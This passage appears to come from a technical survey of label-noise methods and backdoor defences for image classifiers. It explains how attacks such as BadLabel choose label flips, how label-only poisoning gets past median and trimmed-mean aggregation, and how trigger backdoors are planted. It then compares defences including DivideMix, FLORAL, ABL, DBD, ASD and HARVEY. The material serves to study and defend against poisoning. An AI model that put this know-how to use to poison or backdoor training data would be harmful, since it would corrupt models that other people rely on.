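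Measurements on human labels fit this theoretical argument. Fan and Li examined the CIFAR-100N samples that a standard method scored as cleanest. The labels that the method derived from the network's predictions matched the recorded labels 99.7% of the time but were right only 74.7% of the time, so about a quarter of the most trusted labels were wrong. Derived labels are also harder to improve under human noise. For mislabelled samples that the method doubted, TRACE raised the accuracy of the derived labels from 72.9% to 84.7% under 50% symmetric noise, but only from 59.7% to 60.4% on CIFAR-100N.

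Results on synthetic noise can therefore be a poor guide to which score to use. *Rank-Variance Scores for Importance Sampling and Data Pruning under Label Contamination* (2026) compares scores for choosing a smaller training set. Two of the scores ranked in the same order under every synthetic corruption, but in the opposite order on human labels with 40% errors. Choosing samples by EL2N, which data pruning uses to find informative hard examples, gave a subset with 92% wrong labels. A network trained on it learned people's consistent confusions between classes and reached 5.4% accuracy, below random guessing. Choosing by AUM gave an almost clean subset and 76.9% accuracy.

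### Correction with a perfectly known transition matrix

Some methods keep every sample and instead adjust the loss with the transition matrix T, whose entry Tₖᵧ is the chance that a sample of class k is labelled y. In forward correction, the network predicts the true class, and the loss converts this prediction into a prediction of the recorded label y:

L = −ln Σₖ Tₖᵧ pₖ

In the cluster of 100 trucks with 20 wrong labels, forward correction with the right matrix raises the best shared prediction for "truck" from 0.8 to 1.0, because the matrix accounts for the wrong labels. With unlimited data, this method would give the best possible classifier.

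In practice, loss correction often does worse than sample selection, and researchers have usually blamed errors in estimating the matrix T. Feng and colleagues tested this explanation by giving the method the true matrix and training an 18-layer network on CIFAR for 800 epochs. Accuracy rose to an early peak above that of plain training, then fell until the correction made no difference.

The network can still lower the corrected loss by memorising wrong labels. For a truck labelled "automobile", the loss is −ln 0.2 ≈ 1.61 if the network is certain the picture shows a truck and −ln 0.8 ≈ 0.22 if it is certain the picture shows an automobile. If the network gives "truck" a probability of 0.9 and "automobile" 0.1, the corrected gradient still pushes towards the wrong label, with a strength of 0.21 compared with 0.9 without correction. Feng and colleagues prove that, when every picture has one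 label and the noise is symmetric, the corrected loss is lowest when the network reproduces each recorded label.

Selection avoids this problem wherever it identifies a wrong label, because the model can't memorise a label that isn't in the loss. Feng and colleagues also compared a perfect split with a perfect matrix. The split gave higher accuracy when each picture had one label, but correction with the matrix was nearly as accurate when each had ten. With ten noisy labels, the most common one is usually the true class, so there is less to gain from memorising any single label.

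Leading selection methods also benefit from their other components. When Feng and colleagues added self-supervised pretraining and blended images to forward correction, accuracy on Clothing1M rose from 69.8% to 72.2%, compared with 74.8% for DivideMix. On CIFAR-10 with 50% noise, accuracy rose from 79.8% to 88.8%, compared with 94.6% for DivideMix. At 90% noise, correction with a frozen encoder reached 82.5%, compared with 76.0% for DivideMix. At most of the lower noise rates, correction still trails selection by several points, though Feng and colleagues call the results competitive.

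Correction has an advantage over selection when the probabilities themselves matter. Its predictions were better calibrated, meaning that those made with 80% confidence were right closer to 80% of the time. *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (2026) found a similar benefit on CIFAR-10N with the classes reduced to animals and vehicles. Adjusting a pretrained model's probabilities to match the raw human votes made them less accurate, but allowing for estimated label errors made them more accurate.

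### Comparing methods that delete different amounts

A cleaning method can seem more precise because it removes fewer samples. Chen, Yu and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Unmasking Removal-Budget Confounding*, using the combined method from Fang and colleagues. They corrupted 5% to 40% of CIFAR-10. Of the corrupted samples, 90% had symmetric label noise and 10% were visual outliers that replaced the original pictures.

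They fitted mixtures with two, three or four groups and kept only the cleanest group. In the table, the number of samples removed is calculated from their reported error rates, and the other figures are percentages.

| Corruption | Groups | Samples removed | Precision | Label errors removed | Outliers removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2 | 7,300 | 33.5 | 99.5 | 89.2 |
| 5% | 3 | 16,600 | 15.0 | 100.0 | 98.4 |
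| 5% | 4 | 18,100 | 13.8 | 100.0 | 98.4 |
| 40% | 2 | 18,700 | 96.7 | 94.3 | 57.2 |
| 40% | 3 | 23,800 | 82.2 | 98.6 | 92.6 |
| 40% | 4 | 25,700 | 76.9 | 99.2 | 95.7 |

When Chen and colleagues removed the same number of samples at 5% corruption, taking the most suspect first, precision was between 33.5% and 33.6% whether they used two, three or four groups. Two groups seem more than twice as precise as three or four when the number removed is allowed to differ.

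A redesign of the method produced a similarly misleading improvement. Chen and colleagues added a distance measure, used four groups and kept the two cleanest. The average number of clean samples removed fell from 7,389 to 2,289, but using the old scores with the same four groups removed slightly fewer, 2,054. When every four-group version had to remove as many samples as the original three-group method, each removed about 7,560 clean samples.

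Some differences remain at equal removal rates. At 40% corruption, the two-group ranking becomes much worse near its end. Finding 98% of the corrupted samples means discarding 78% of the clean ones, compared with about 14% for three or four groups. At 90% recall, the rankings differ little. They also differ at 5% corruption, where AUPRC is 0.57 with two groups and 0.38 with four. Chen and colleagues tested only one cleaning method and synthetic corruption, though the results on 100 ImageNet classes were similar.

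Pickler and colleagues make every detector flag exactly as many samples as there are wrong labels, so all detectors remove the same number. Precision and recall are then equal, and one number can report both. In most of their tests, the best detector averaged the network's predicted probabilities over training and compared the recorded label's probability with the highest probability among the other labels, much as AUM does with logits.

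The outliers in the table were harder to find than the label errors. With two groups at 40% corruption, the method missed 43% of the outliers, but its overall recall was still 91% because nine in ten corrupted samples were label errors. High overall recall can therefore occur despite poor detection of altered inputs.

### Which clean samples are lost

Chen and colleagues call a clean sample hard if its EL2N score is in the top 20% of its recorded class. Hard samples made up 53% of the clean samples removed at 5% corruption, 74% at 10%, 12% at 20% and 0.1% at 40%.

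The drop at high corruption probably comes from defining hard samples as the hardest 20% of the dataset, which is 10,000 samples. At 40% corruption, the 20,000 corrupted samples are more than enough to fill that group, so hardly any clean samples can count as hard. At 5%, about 2,500 of the group are corrupted and about 7,500 are clean. If the 53% refers to the three-group version, which removed about 14,100 clean samples, then about 7,500 of those were hard. The method would then have discarded nearly all the hard clean samples to remove 2,500 corrupted ones. EL2N is also one of the method's own scores, so an independent measure of difficulty might give a lower share.

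The split can discard all the clean samples of a class. *Benchmarking Real-World Medical Image Classification with Noisy Labels* (2025) tested Co-teaching on skin images with 20% instance-dependent noise. Co-teaching kept almost every clean sample of the largest class but discarded all those of two small classes early in training, and the network's accuracy on those two classes was zero. The clean samples in these two classes had higher losses than most of the mislabelled samples in the dataset. DISC, a newer selection method, also discarded all the clean samples of one of them.

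Small-loss selection can also fail with a frozen encoder. *Rethinking Noise-Robust Training for Frozen Vision Foundation Models* (2026) instead keeps samples whose label matches the prediction of a simple classifier, then trains a larger one on them. On a skin image dataset with 40% symmetric noise, this method raised the score from 40.9 to 51.7. It also added 4.4 points when the labels were clean, so part of the improvement probably comes from the larger classifier.

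### No opponent

None of the corrupted samples in these experiments was designed to evade the method. The synthetic errors were random, and the people who mislabelled pictures had no reason to agree on a target class or to keep the loss low. The outliers come closest to poisoned inputs, but they were not designed to plant a behaviour in the model. The experiments measure clean accuracy, calibration and the number of corrupted samples found, but not attack success rate.

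## Wrong labels chosen to defeat the loss

The most direct way to test label-noise methods against an attacker is to let the attacker choose which labels are wrong and leave the images unchanged. BadLabel, an attack by Zhang, Song and colleagues, does this to lower the trained model's overall accuracy. On CIFAR-10, DivideMix reaches 95.1% accuracy with 40% symmetric noise, but only 58.4% with 40% BadLabel noise.

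### How BadLabel chooses its flips

The attack needs a classifier f that is learning the right labels. It looks for the label changes that would raise this classifier's loss the most. In outline, with N samples and a share ρ of labels to flip, the objective is

max over ỹ of Σᵢ ℓ(f(xᵢ), ỹᵢ), with at most ρN labels changed

where ỹᵢ is the new label of sample i and ℓ is cross-entropy. The loss for class c is −ln p꜀, so the worst label for a picture is the class that the classifier finds least likely. Flipping to that class raises the loss by ln(p_right / p_least).

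Suppose the classifier gives a typical truck a probability of 0.999 for "truck" and 0.00001 for "frog", its least likely class. Labelling it "frog" raises the loss by 11.5. A blurred truck might get 0.55 for "truck", 0.44 for "automobile" and 0.001 for "frog". Labelling this one "frog" raises the loss by 6.3, while "automobile", the label a person might choose by mistake, raises it by only 0.2. An attacker who can change only a limited number of labels therefore changes those of typical trucks, which are far from the boundary between classes. Similar pictures get similar predictions, so the attack tends to choose them together and give them the same wrong label.

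An attack that chooses label flips to maximise the loss can still produce wrong labels with a low loss, because the two losses come from different networks. The flips have a very high loss for a classifier that has learned the right labels, but the defender's network learns from the flipped ones.

If an attacker labels 90 of 100 typical trucks "frog", the wrong labels are the majority, as in the earlier cluster with 60 mislabelled trucks. They end up with a loss of 0.11, and the ten remaining right labels with a loss of 2.30. Many of the remaining right labels elsewhere in the class belong to unusual trucks, which the network learns later. If it gives those labels a probability of 0.5, their loss is 0.69, well above the wrong labels' 0.11. Clusters that the attacker left alone also have low losses, so the losses of right and wrong labels overlap across the dataset.

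### Results on CIFAR-10

Zhang and colleagues tested plain training, eleven label-noise methods, and their own defence, Robust DivideMix. The table gives test accuracy under BadLabel, in percent.

| Method | 20% flipped | 40% | 60% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain training | 76.8 | 58.8 | 39.6 | 17.8 |
| DivideMix | 84.8 | 58.4 | 28.4 | 6.9 |
| Robust DivideMix | 92.1 | 86.7 | 76.5 | 27.4 |

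At 20%, DivideMix still helps, although it does much worse than the 96.1% that *XMix* lists for it under 20% symmetric noise. At 40% the split doesn't help, and at 60% and 80% it lowers accuracy. DivideMix's 6.9% is below the 10% expected from random guessing. The split removes labels that differ from the network's predictions, so if the network has learned the wrong labels first, it removes mostly correct ones.

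A network that memorises random errors ends up about as inaccurate as one trained on BadLabel. *Learning to Forget with Information Divergence Reweighted Objectives for Noisy Labels* (Birrell and Ebrahimi, 2025) reports accuracies of 75.5%, 58.5%, 39.2% and 19.0% for plain training run to the last epoch at the same four rates of symmetric noise. The networks may differ, so the comparison is rough. Unlike symmetric noise, BadLabel can also take away the benefit of splitting the data.

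This happens abruptly with ProMix, a method that refines its selection of clean samples in several stages. It scores 95.0% with 20% of labels flipped, better than Robust DivideMix, but only 48.4% with 40% flipped. Under symmetric noise its score barely changes, and *XMix* lists it as 97.7% at a noise rate of 20% and 97.4% at 50%. The sharp drop probably occurs because ProMix can repair a cluster while most of its labels are right, but reinforces the error once most are wrong.

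### Other methods that trust the majority

Other label-noise methods rely on the same majority. *XMix* estimates the noise rate by counting how often a picture's nearest neighbours share its recorded label. With 40% of labels wrong at random in ten classes, two pictures of trucks have the same label about 38% of the time. In a block of trucks where 90% are labelled "frog", two pictures have the same label 82% of the time, so the block looks cleaner than the randomly corrupted class even though most of its labels are wrong. *XMix* also adds neighbours with the same label to its clean group, so accepting one truck labelled "frog" could bring in many others.

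Birrell and Ebrahimi's method, ANTIDOTE, keeps all the samples but gives less weight to those with a high loss. In one version, a sample with loss ℓ has a weight proportional to exp(−ℓ/λ), and the method adjusts λ during training. If λ is 1, each of the ten correctly labelled trucks above counts one ninth as much as each of the ninety "frogs".

Birrell and Ebrahimi prove that, under certain conditions, their ANTIDOTE objective recovers the true labels even when the errors depend on the picture. One condition is that every picture has the same chance of keeping its right label, and that this chance is higher than that of getting any particular wrong label. BadLabel violates this condition because the pictures it selects always get a wrong label. Birrell and Ebrahimi also present ANTIDOTE as useful against altered labels, but their evidence comes from symmetric, asymmetric, human and real-world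 errors. ANTIDOTE raises accuracy from 75.3% to 84.6% on CIFAR-10 with 40% asymmetric noise, but this is little evidence of how it would handle flips chosen to have a low loss.

The loss can also fail to separate wrong labels from right ones when there is no attacker. *Benchmarking Instance-Dependent Label Noise with Controlled Corruptions* (2026) degrades pictures to create uncertainty about their labels. When a wrong label remains plausible for a degraded picture, a network fits it as easily as a right one, and the two peaks in the losses merge. A person might also accept such a label, but BadLabel gets a similar result with labels that a person would reject at once.

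### How Robust DivideMix restores the two groups

Robust DivideMix changes the score before the split and leaves most of DivideMix's training in place. At each epoch it does the following:

1. It shifts each recorded label slightly in the direction that raises the loss.
2. It recomputes the losses to find out which have risen most.
3. It fits a mixture model to the new losses and checks how quickly the fit converges.
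4. If two groups appear, it keeps the labels of a small, mostly clean group and uses semi-supervised training.

A label can shift slightly because it is a vector with one entry per class. The derivative of cross-entropy with respect to the entry for class c is −ln p꜀. In the simplest version of the first step, the method adds s times this derivative to every entry, where s is a small step size. The loss then rises by

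s Σ꜀ (ln p꜀)²

Suppose two samples both have a probability of 0.5 for their recorded class, and so a loss of 0.69. The other two classes have probabilities of 0.49 and 0.01 for the first sample, and 0.25 each for the second. With s = 0.1, the first loss rises by 2.2 and the second by 0.4. The original loss could not separate these samples, but the perturbed loss can, because it depends on the probabilities of all three classes.

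The convergence check is meant to test whether the data contain two groups. When the groups are far apart, nearly every sample has a posterior close to 0 or 1 after a few rounds, and the curves stop moving. When the groups overlap, each round changes many posteriors a little, which moves the curves again, so the fit takes much longer. Fast convergence is therefore evidence of two groups, but it can't show which group has the right labels.

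Robust DivideMix gains 7 points over DivideMix at 20% noise, 28 at 40%, 48 at 60% and 20 at 80%. But it can do much worse than DivideMix on ordinary errors. With 80% symmetric noise, it scores 61.6%, compared with 82.0% for DivideMix in the same tests. One possible reason is that the increase in the formula depends only on the prediction and not on the recorded label, so it can worsen a ranking that the plain loss already gets right.

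The true drop in accuracy may be larger, because *XMix* lists DivideMix at 93.2% under 80% symmetric noise, 11 points above the rerun by Zhang and colleagues. Differences in tuning could explain some of that gap, and *XMix* criticises selection methods for needing to know the noise rate in advance. The choice between the two methods depends on the noise rate and on whether the errors are accidental, and a defender who suspects an attack seldom knows either.

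*Mitigating Label Noise using Prompt-Based Hyperbolic Meta-Learning in Open-Set Domain Generalization* (2024) used the defence from the BadLabel paper as a baseline for a harder task, in which a network must handle new styles of picture and unfamiliar classes. With 50% symmetric noise, the defence averaged 38.8% accuracy on the familiar classes, compared with 48.6% for ODGNet, a method built for that task. The defence scored slightly higher than ODGNet, 43.8 against 42.0, on a combined measure that also includes recognition of unfamiliar classes.

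Zhang and colleagues also released the flipped labels as fixed datasets. The gains of Robust DivideMix therefore apply to an attack that was not designed against it. An adaptive attacker could choose label flips that target the perturbed loss.

### Who could flip this many labels

Flipping 20% of CIFAR-10 means changing 10,000 labels, and few attackers control that many. *Approaching the Harm of Gradient Attacks While Only Flipping Labels* (El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi, 2025) lists several ways to change labels without altering the inputs. An attacker might compromise the annotation software, work for the company that supplies the data, or control some of the crowd workers. The first two could in principle let the attacker change any share of the labels. Crowd workers can change only the labels assigned to them, and having several workers vote on each label would reduce their influence further.

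Flips on this scale are also easy to find by hand. If 20% of labels are wrong, someone who checks 20 random pictures has a 99% chance of seeing at least one wrong label. If 3% are wrong, the chance is 46%, and it takes about 100 pictures to raise it to 95%. A typical truck labelled "frog" also doesn't look like an honest mistake. So although BadLabel at high rates is a good test of the assumptions behind a split, it is a poor model of a careful attacker.

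### Damage from fewer flips

El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi studied smaller budgets in distributed training, where several participants compute gradients on their own data and a server averages them. The attacker can read the model and gradients but change only labels. In each round, they pick the labels that push the average gradient furthest from the honest direction.

For a linear classifier, the attacker can easily compute the best choice. Suppose the next honest update would raise a picture's logit for "truck" by 0.3, lower "automobile" by 0.1 and lower "deer" by 0.2. The attacker labels the picture "deer", the class whose logit would fall most. The benefit of the flip is the difference between the changes for "truck" and "deer", 0.3 − (−0.2) = 0.5. The attacker computes this benefit for every picture it can relabel and flips those with the largest values. El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi prove that no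 other choice within the budget opposes the honest gradient more in that round, though this doesn't guarantee the lowest accuracy at the end of training.

On MNIST and CIFAR-10, flipping 5% of the labels in each round measurably reduced the accuracy of a linear classifier and a small two-layer network. Flips chosen by the attack generally did more damage than the same number of random flips.

The share of the data an attacker controlled mattered more than how many labels they could flip within it. An attacker could flip 5% of all labels by controlling half the data and flipping one label in ten, or by controlling 5% and flipping every label. In a test with two classes of MNIST digits, controlling more of the data often did more damage because the attacker had more images to choose from. A few flips by each of many annotators are therefore more worrying than the same total from one annotator,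 and harder to trace.

The attack also worked against two common safeguards, one that replaces the average with the median of each gradient component and one that discards the largest and smallest 10% of values before averaging. A malicious gradient is hard to spot because it comes from a real picture with a permitted label. The attacker's gradients were on average between 0.04% and 2.8% longer than those of honest participants, so a score based on gradient length alone would be little help in detecting them.

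Unlike someone tampering with a stored dataset, this attacker has access to the current model and can change the labels in every round. Over 200 epochs, the attack may therefore alter far more than 5% of the samples at one time or another. Without access to the current model, the attacker would have to train a substitute, which El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi expect to weaken the attack. An attacker who controls only a few percent of the labels may prefer a backdoor, which lowers the model's clean accuracy by only about three points, according to Dey and Islam.

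### Training against a simulated attacker

A defender can also try to limit the influence of any single label without deciding which labels are wrong. Bal, Cevher and Muehlebach (2025), in *Adversarial Training for Defense Against Label Poisoning Attacks*, do this with FLORAL, a method based on support vector machines. A support vector machine, or SVM, classifies an input by a weighted vote of training samples:

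f(x) = sign(Σⱼ λⱼ yⱼ k(x, xⱼ) + b)

The labels yⱼ are +1 or −1, k measures how similar two inputs are, and b is a constant. Each weight λⱼ lies between 0 and a fixed limit C. Samples well inside their own class get a weight of zero, so the boundary depends only on the others, which are called support vectors.

FLORAL trains the SVM against a simulated attacker. In each round the attacker ranks the samples by λ and flips the labels of a random half of those at the top. The SVM adjusts its weights to the altered labels, and the next round starts from the new weights. With only two classes, flipping a label that was already wrong makes it right. Bal and colleagues found that the process corrected 25% to 35% of the poisoned labels.

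They considered but rejected a simulated attacker that maximises the loss, much like BadLabel. Such an attacker flips the samples furthest from the boundary, and they argue that these flips are easy to recognise and that an SVM tolerates outliers. Their argument is reasonable for isolated flips, but it fails in one of their own experiments. On a small synthetic dataset, they flipped points far from the boundary of a linear classifier. With 25% of labels flipped, final accuracy fell from 96.8% to 71.7% for an ordinary SVM and from 96.0% to 64.7% for a neural network. FLORAL's final accuracy was 76.8%. When many distant points are flipped, they are no longer outliers, and a classifier trained on them doesn't learn the boundary that would expose them.

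Smaller budgets also did damage. The neural network lost 3 points with 5% of labels flipped and 10 points with 10%.

Bal and colleagues then used IMDB, a set of 50,000 film reviews labelled positive or negative, and flipped the labels that most influenced the language model RoBERTa. The SVMs used features from a fine-tuned RoBERTa. The table gives final test accuracy in percent.

| Method | No flips | 10% flipped | 25% | 40% |
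|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 91.1 | 90.3 | 86.1 | 77.2 |
| Ordinary SVM | 91.1 | 90.4 | 88.9 | 85.8 |
| FLORAL | 91.1 | 90.4 | 89.0 | 86.4 |
| SVM after relabelling by neighbours | 91.1 | 90.1 | 87.7 | 70.6 |

With 40% of the labels wrong, FLORAL is 9.2 points ahead of RoBERTa, and an ordinary SVM is 8.7 points ahead. Most of FLORAL's benefit therefore comes from training a simple classifier on fixed features, while its simulated attacker adds about half a point. The benefit of using fixed features may vary with the labels used to tune them.

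Relabelling by neighbours comes closest to the methods that split a training set, because it uses nearby labels to decide which labels to change. Bal and colleagues gave it an advantage by matching its settings to the true share of flipped labels. With 40% of labels flipped, it still scored 15 points below an SVM trained on all the recorded labels unchanged.

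## Backdoors with a trigger in the input

In the earlier cluster of 100 trucks, the wrong labels have a high loss because many similar pictures have the right label. A trigger removes this conflict because every training picture with the trigger has the same label. The trigger therefore predicts the recorded label better than anything else in the picture.

Suppose an attacker puts a small sticker on 2,500 of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training pictures, drawn evenly from the nine classes other than "deer", and relabels them all "deer". About 278 of the 5,000 trucks have the sticker. If a network's features ignore the sticker, it can't distinguish these trucks from the rest, and its best prediction for any truck is 94.4% "truck" and 5.6% "deer". The stickered trucks therefore have a loss of 2.89 and the other trucks a loss of 0.06. The poisoned trucks look like ordinary label noise, so the small-loss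 rule rejects them.

If the network does detect the sticker, it can give "deer" a probability close to 1 whenever the sticker is present, and the loss on the poisoned trucks falls to almost zero. The sticker is also easier to learn than a truck. It looks the same in all 2,500 pictures, so their gradients point in similar directions, whereas trucks vary in shape, colour and angle. Early in training, the network may still give "truck" a probability of only 0.5 for ordinary trucks, which is a loss of 0.69. The small-loss rule then ranks the poisoned trucks as more likely to be clean than the ordinary ones.

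### Isolating the lowest losses

*Anti-Backdoor Learning* (Li, Koren and colleagues, 2021) found this reversed order with nine attacks, each of which poisoned 10% of CIFAR-10. The average loss fell much faster on poisoned samples than on clean ones in the first few epochs. For six of the nine attacks, the loss on poisoned samples was almost zero after two epochs. It fell faster for more effective attacks and for larger shares of poison. Li and colleagues argue that attackers can't avoid this, because a trigger that is hard to learn either fails or needs many more poisoned samples.

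Deleting the samples with the lowest loss is still not enough. Some poisoned samples have a high loss even when the average is low, and several of the attacks work with only 50 or 100 poisoned samples. If the defender waits beyond about epoch 20, many clean samples also have a low loss.

Their method, ABL, therefore widens the gap first and then uses a few suspect samples to undo the backdoor:

1. In early training, it replaces the loss ℓ with sign(ℓ − γ) · ℓ, where γ is 0.5. When a sample's loss drops below 0.5, the sign changes and training pushes the loss back up. Clean samples hover around 0.5, a probability of 0.61 for the recorded label, while poisoned samples fall fast enough to get below it.
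2. Once the average loss levels off, it isolates the 1% of samples with the lowest loss.
3. For the rest of training, it lowers the loss on the remaining samples and raises it on the isolated ones. This second part is called unlearning.

If 5,000 of 50,000 samples are poisoned, isolating 500 samples leaves at least 4,500 poisoned ones in training. Unlearning can still work because all the poisoned samples share one trigger and one target class. Raising the loss on a few hundred stickered pictures labelled "deer" weakens the link between the sticker and "deer" for all the other stickered pictures too. According to Li and colleagues, isolating 1% of the training set is enough even when half of it is poisoned.

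### Features learned without labels

Huang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Backdoor Defense via Decoupling the Training Process*, use the opposite rule. Their method, DBD, doubts the samples with the highest loss, as label-noise methods do. It first tries to keep the trigger out of the features:

1. It trains most of the network on the pictures alone with SimCLR, a method that learns similar features for two altered copies of the same picture and different features for different pictures. The alterations damage many triggers, and without labels nothing ties a trigger to its target class.
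2. It freezes these features and trains only the final layers on all the recorded labels.
3. It trusts the half of the samples with the lowest loss and fine-tunes the whole network with semi-supervised training, using the other half without labels.

After the first step, a truck image with the sticker has features similar to those of other truck images. It is labeled "deer" instead of "truck", so its loss in the second step is high.

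The second step uses symmetric cross-entropy, a loss designed for noisy labels. If p is the predicted probability of the recorded label, the loss is

L = α(−ln p) + βC(1 − p)

where α, β and C are constants. The first term is ordinary cross-entropy, which pulls 50 times as hard on a sample with p = 0.01 as on one with p = 0.5. The second term, reverse cross-entropy, pulls equally hard at every p. With the usual constants, the ratio drops from 50 to about 2, so the poisoned outliers have much less influence on the final layers.

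Huang and colleagues tested DBD on CIFAR-10 against BadNets and three other attacks. Blend lays a faint picture over the whole image, WaNet warps the image slightly, and the clean-label attack alters only images that already belong to the target class. The clean-label attack poisoned 2.5% of the training set, and the others poisoned 5%. The table gives attack success rates and the range of clean accuracy, in percent.

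| Version | BadNets | Blend | Clean-label | WaNet | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 100 | 98.3 | 99.2 | 98.6 | 94.1–94.9 |
| DBD | 1.0 | 1.7 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 91.2–92.4 |
| DBD with features learned from labels | 100 | 99.9 | 98.5 | 98.4 | 81.9–93.7 |
| Label-free features, no split | 5.1 | 6.2 | 5.4 | 7.1 | 81.2–82.3 |

The third row, where the network learns its features from the recorded labels, is close to using DivideMix on backdoored data. The attacks succeed almost every time, because the features already include the trigger and the split classifies the poisoned samples as clean. The last row shows that most of DBD's protection comes from the label-free features. The split and the fine-tuning lower the attack success rate further, but their main benefit is to raise clean accuracy by about ten points.

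ABL and DBD can therefore both work, even though ABL treats low-loss samples as suspect and DBD high-loss ones. A defender should suspect low-loss samples if the model's features encode the trigger, and high-loss samples otherwise.

But leaving out the labels doesn't guarantee that poisoned samples will have a high loss. In *Two Sides of the Same Coin*, Zhao and Wressnegger (2025) ran DBD on Tiny-ImageNet, a set of small pictures in 200 classes. In the BadNets test, the half that DBD marked as suspect contained only 0.45% of the poisoned samples, compared with about 50% for a random half, and the attack success rate was 100%. They attribute this failure to the difficulty of learning good features for this dataset. If the final layers can't easily recognise the classes, the trigger may again be the easiest feature for them to use.

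The results in the two papers also differ on CIFAR-10. With the same type of 18-layer network, Zhao and Wressnegger measured an attack success rate of 99.9% for Blend against DBD, compared with 1.7% in the original tests. They poisoned 10% of the data instead of 5%, but Huang and colleagues found that DBD still worked at 20%, so the higher poisoning rate alone probably doesn't explain the gap.

### Starting from a few verified samples

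*Backdoor Defense via Adaptively Splitting Poisoned Dataset* (Gao, Bai and colleagues, 2023) introduces ASD, a method that starts from ten verified samples per class. ASD trains the network on a trusted group of samples with their labels and on the rest without labels, and regroups the samples as training proceeds.

For the first 60 epochs on CIFAR-10, ASD adds only the ten lowest-loss samples per class to the trusted group every five epochs. The network has to learn the real classes from this small group before it trains on many recorded labels. When Gao and colleagues let the group grow faster, it took in many poisoned samples and the defence failed, especially against WaNet and the clean-label attack. From epoch 60 to epoch 90, the trusted group is the half of the whole dataset with the lowest loss.

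By epoch 90, the network has learned mostly from clean labels, so poisoned samples have a high loss. Difficult clean samples do too, so the loss can't separate the two groups. In each of the last 30 epochs, ASD therefore trains a temporary copy of the network on all the recorded labels for one epoch and measures how far each sample's loss falls.

Suppose a stickered truck labelled "deer" and a clean truck photographed from an odd angle both have a loss of 4.0. ASD trains a copy of the model for one epoch. The copy learns the sticker, so its loss on the first truck falls to 0.1. The odd angle is harder to learn, so its loss on the second truck only falls to 3.0. ASD then discards the copy and treats the samples whose loss fell least as clean, including the second truck. Without this stage, clean accuracy was only about 80%.

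Across six attacks on CIFAR-10, ASD had an average attack success rate of 1.1% and an average clean accuracy of 93.3%, compared with a clean accuracy of 94.2% for an undefended network. ABL, with its settings tuned to each attack, had an average attack success rate of 2.1% and a clean accuracy of 88.7%. DBD had a clean accuracy of 91.5%. It kept the attack success rate below 1% for five attacks but failed completely against the sixth, which raised its average to 17.0%. ASD took about three times as long as ABL and less than a quarter as long as DBD.

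ASD depends on its verified samples being clean. Gao and colleagues replaced some of the 100 verified samples with poisoned ones. With up to three, the attack success rate stayed below 5%. With four, it jumped to 99.9% for Blend and 98.9% for the clean-label attack, but stayed low for BadNets and WaNet. An attacker who can get a few poisoned samples past a manual check can therefore defeat the method. The verified samples don't have to come from the dataset under attack. When ASD started from 100 ImageNet pictures, attack success rates on CIFAR-10 were 2.4% to 3.5%.

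Gao and colleagues also tested an adaptive attacker who designs a trigger to make the loss of poisoned samples fall as slowly as that of clean ones. The attack succeeded 99.8% of the time without a defence and 1.4% against ASD. The attacker had to design the trigger on a separate network, and the trigger probably didn't transfer well to the network the defender trained.

### Building a model of the poison

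Zhao and Wressnegger's method, HARVEY, first trains a network that learns the backdoor thoroughly and the real classes badly, then uses it to find the poisoned samples. The other methods described so far try to train a clean model on the poisoned data. Zhao and Wressnegger argue that learning the backdoor is easier, because a backdoor is simpler than the real classes, and that it needs no verified samples.

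HARVEY begins by training an ordinary network for 20 epochs and keeping the half of the dataset with the lowest loss. If 5,000 of 50,000 samples are poisoned and all of them fall in that half, their share doubles from 10% to 20%. HARVEY then starts a new network, called the reference model, and repeats the following steps 20 times:

1. It trains the reference model on the current suspects for ten epochs. It uses ABL's sign-changing loss with γ = 0.01, which limits how closely the model fits the clean samples among them.
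2. For one epoch, it raises the model's loss on the samples that it currently considers clean, leaving out those that the model already misclassifies.
3. It scores the whole dataset again and marks a sample as suspect if the model gives its recorded label a probability above 0.5.
4. It takes the half of these suspects with the lowest loss as the next training group, and adds a few samples from any class that has almost disappeared.

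Each round gives the model a purer sample of the poison, which makes the next selection more accurate. The results stabilise after about ten rounds.

By the last round, the reference model is so biased towards the target class that it also marks most clean samples of that class as suspect. HARVEY therefore rescores the suspects with the reference model from the first round, which still separates poisoned from clean samples, and returns those with a high loss to the clean set. Finally, it trains a new network normally on the clean set.

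Zhao and Wressnegger trained an 18-layer network on CIFAR-10 with 10% of the pictures poisoned. For the clean-label attack, they instead poisoned half of the target class. The Trojan attack uses a small patch designed to activate the network strongly, and the IAB attack generates a different trigger for every picture. CBD, another defence, trains one network briefly so that it learns mainly the backdoor, then trains a second to share as little information with the first as possible. The table gives attack success rates in percent.

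| Attack | No defence | ABL | DBD | CBD | HARVEY |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 100 | 0.4 | 14.7 | 1.5 | 0.6 |
| Trojan | 100 | 1.2 | 100 | 1.9 | 0.9 |
| Blend | 100 | 6.6 | 99.9 | 5.8 | 0.6 |
| Clean-label | 100 | 0.8 | 100 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| IAB | 100 | 6.3 | 83.2 | 69.1 | 0.8 |
| WaNet | 99.9 | 55.8 | 15.3 | 32.7 | 1.2 |

HARVEY's clean accuracy was between 93.1% and 94.0%, almost the same as without a defence, while ABL's fell as low as 79.4%. On Tiny-ImageNet, HARVEY averaged an attack success rate of 0.1% and a clean accuracy of 57.1%. ABL averaged 17.0% and 47.2%, mainly because it failed against Blend.

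The split found at least 98.5% of the poisoned samples in every CIFAR-10 test with this network, but it was less precise. In the BadNets test, 56% of the removed samples were poisoned, so HARVEY discarded about 4,000 of the 45,000 clean samples along with the 5,000 poisoned ones. This lowered clean accuracy by less than half a point. On unpoisoned datasets, HARVEY lowered accuracy by between 0.1 and 1.3 points, so using it when there is no attack does little harm. Training with HARVEY on CIFAR-10 took 0.95 hours, compared with 0.52 for ordinary training and 19 for DBD.

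Without step 2, clean accuracy fell to between 81% and 88%, because the reference model also learned clean samples and the split discarded too many of them. Using the suspects as unlabelled data in the final training took six times as long and made little difference to accuracy, because the full method already splits the data so well.

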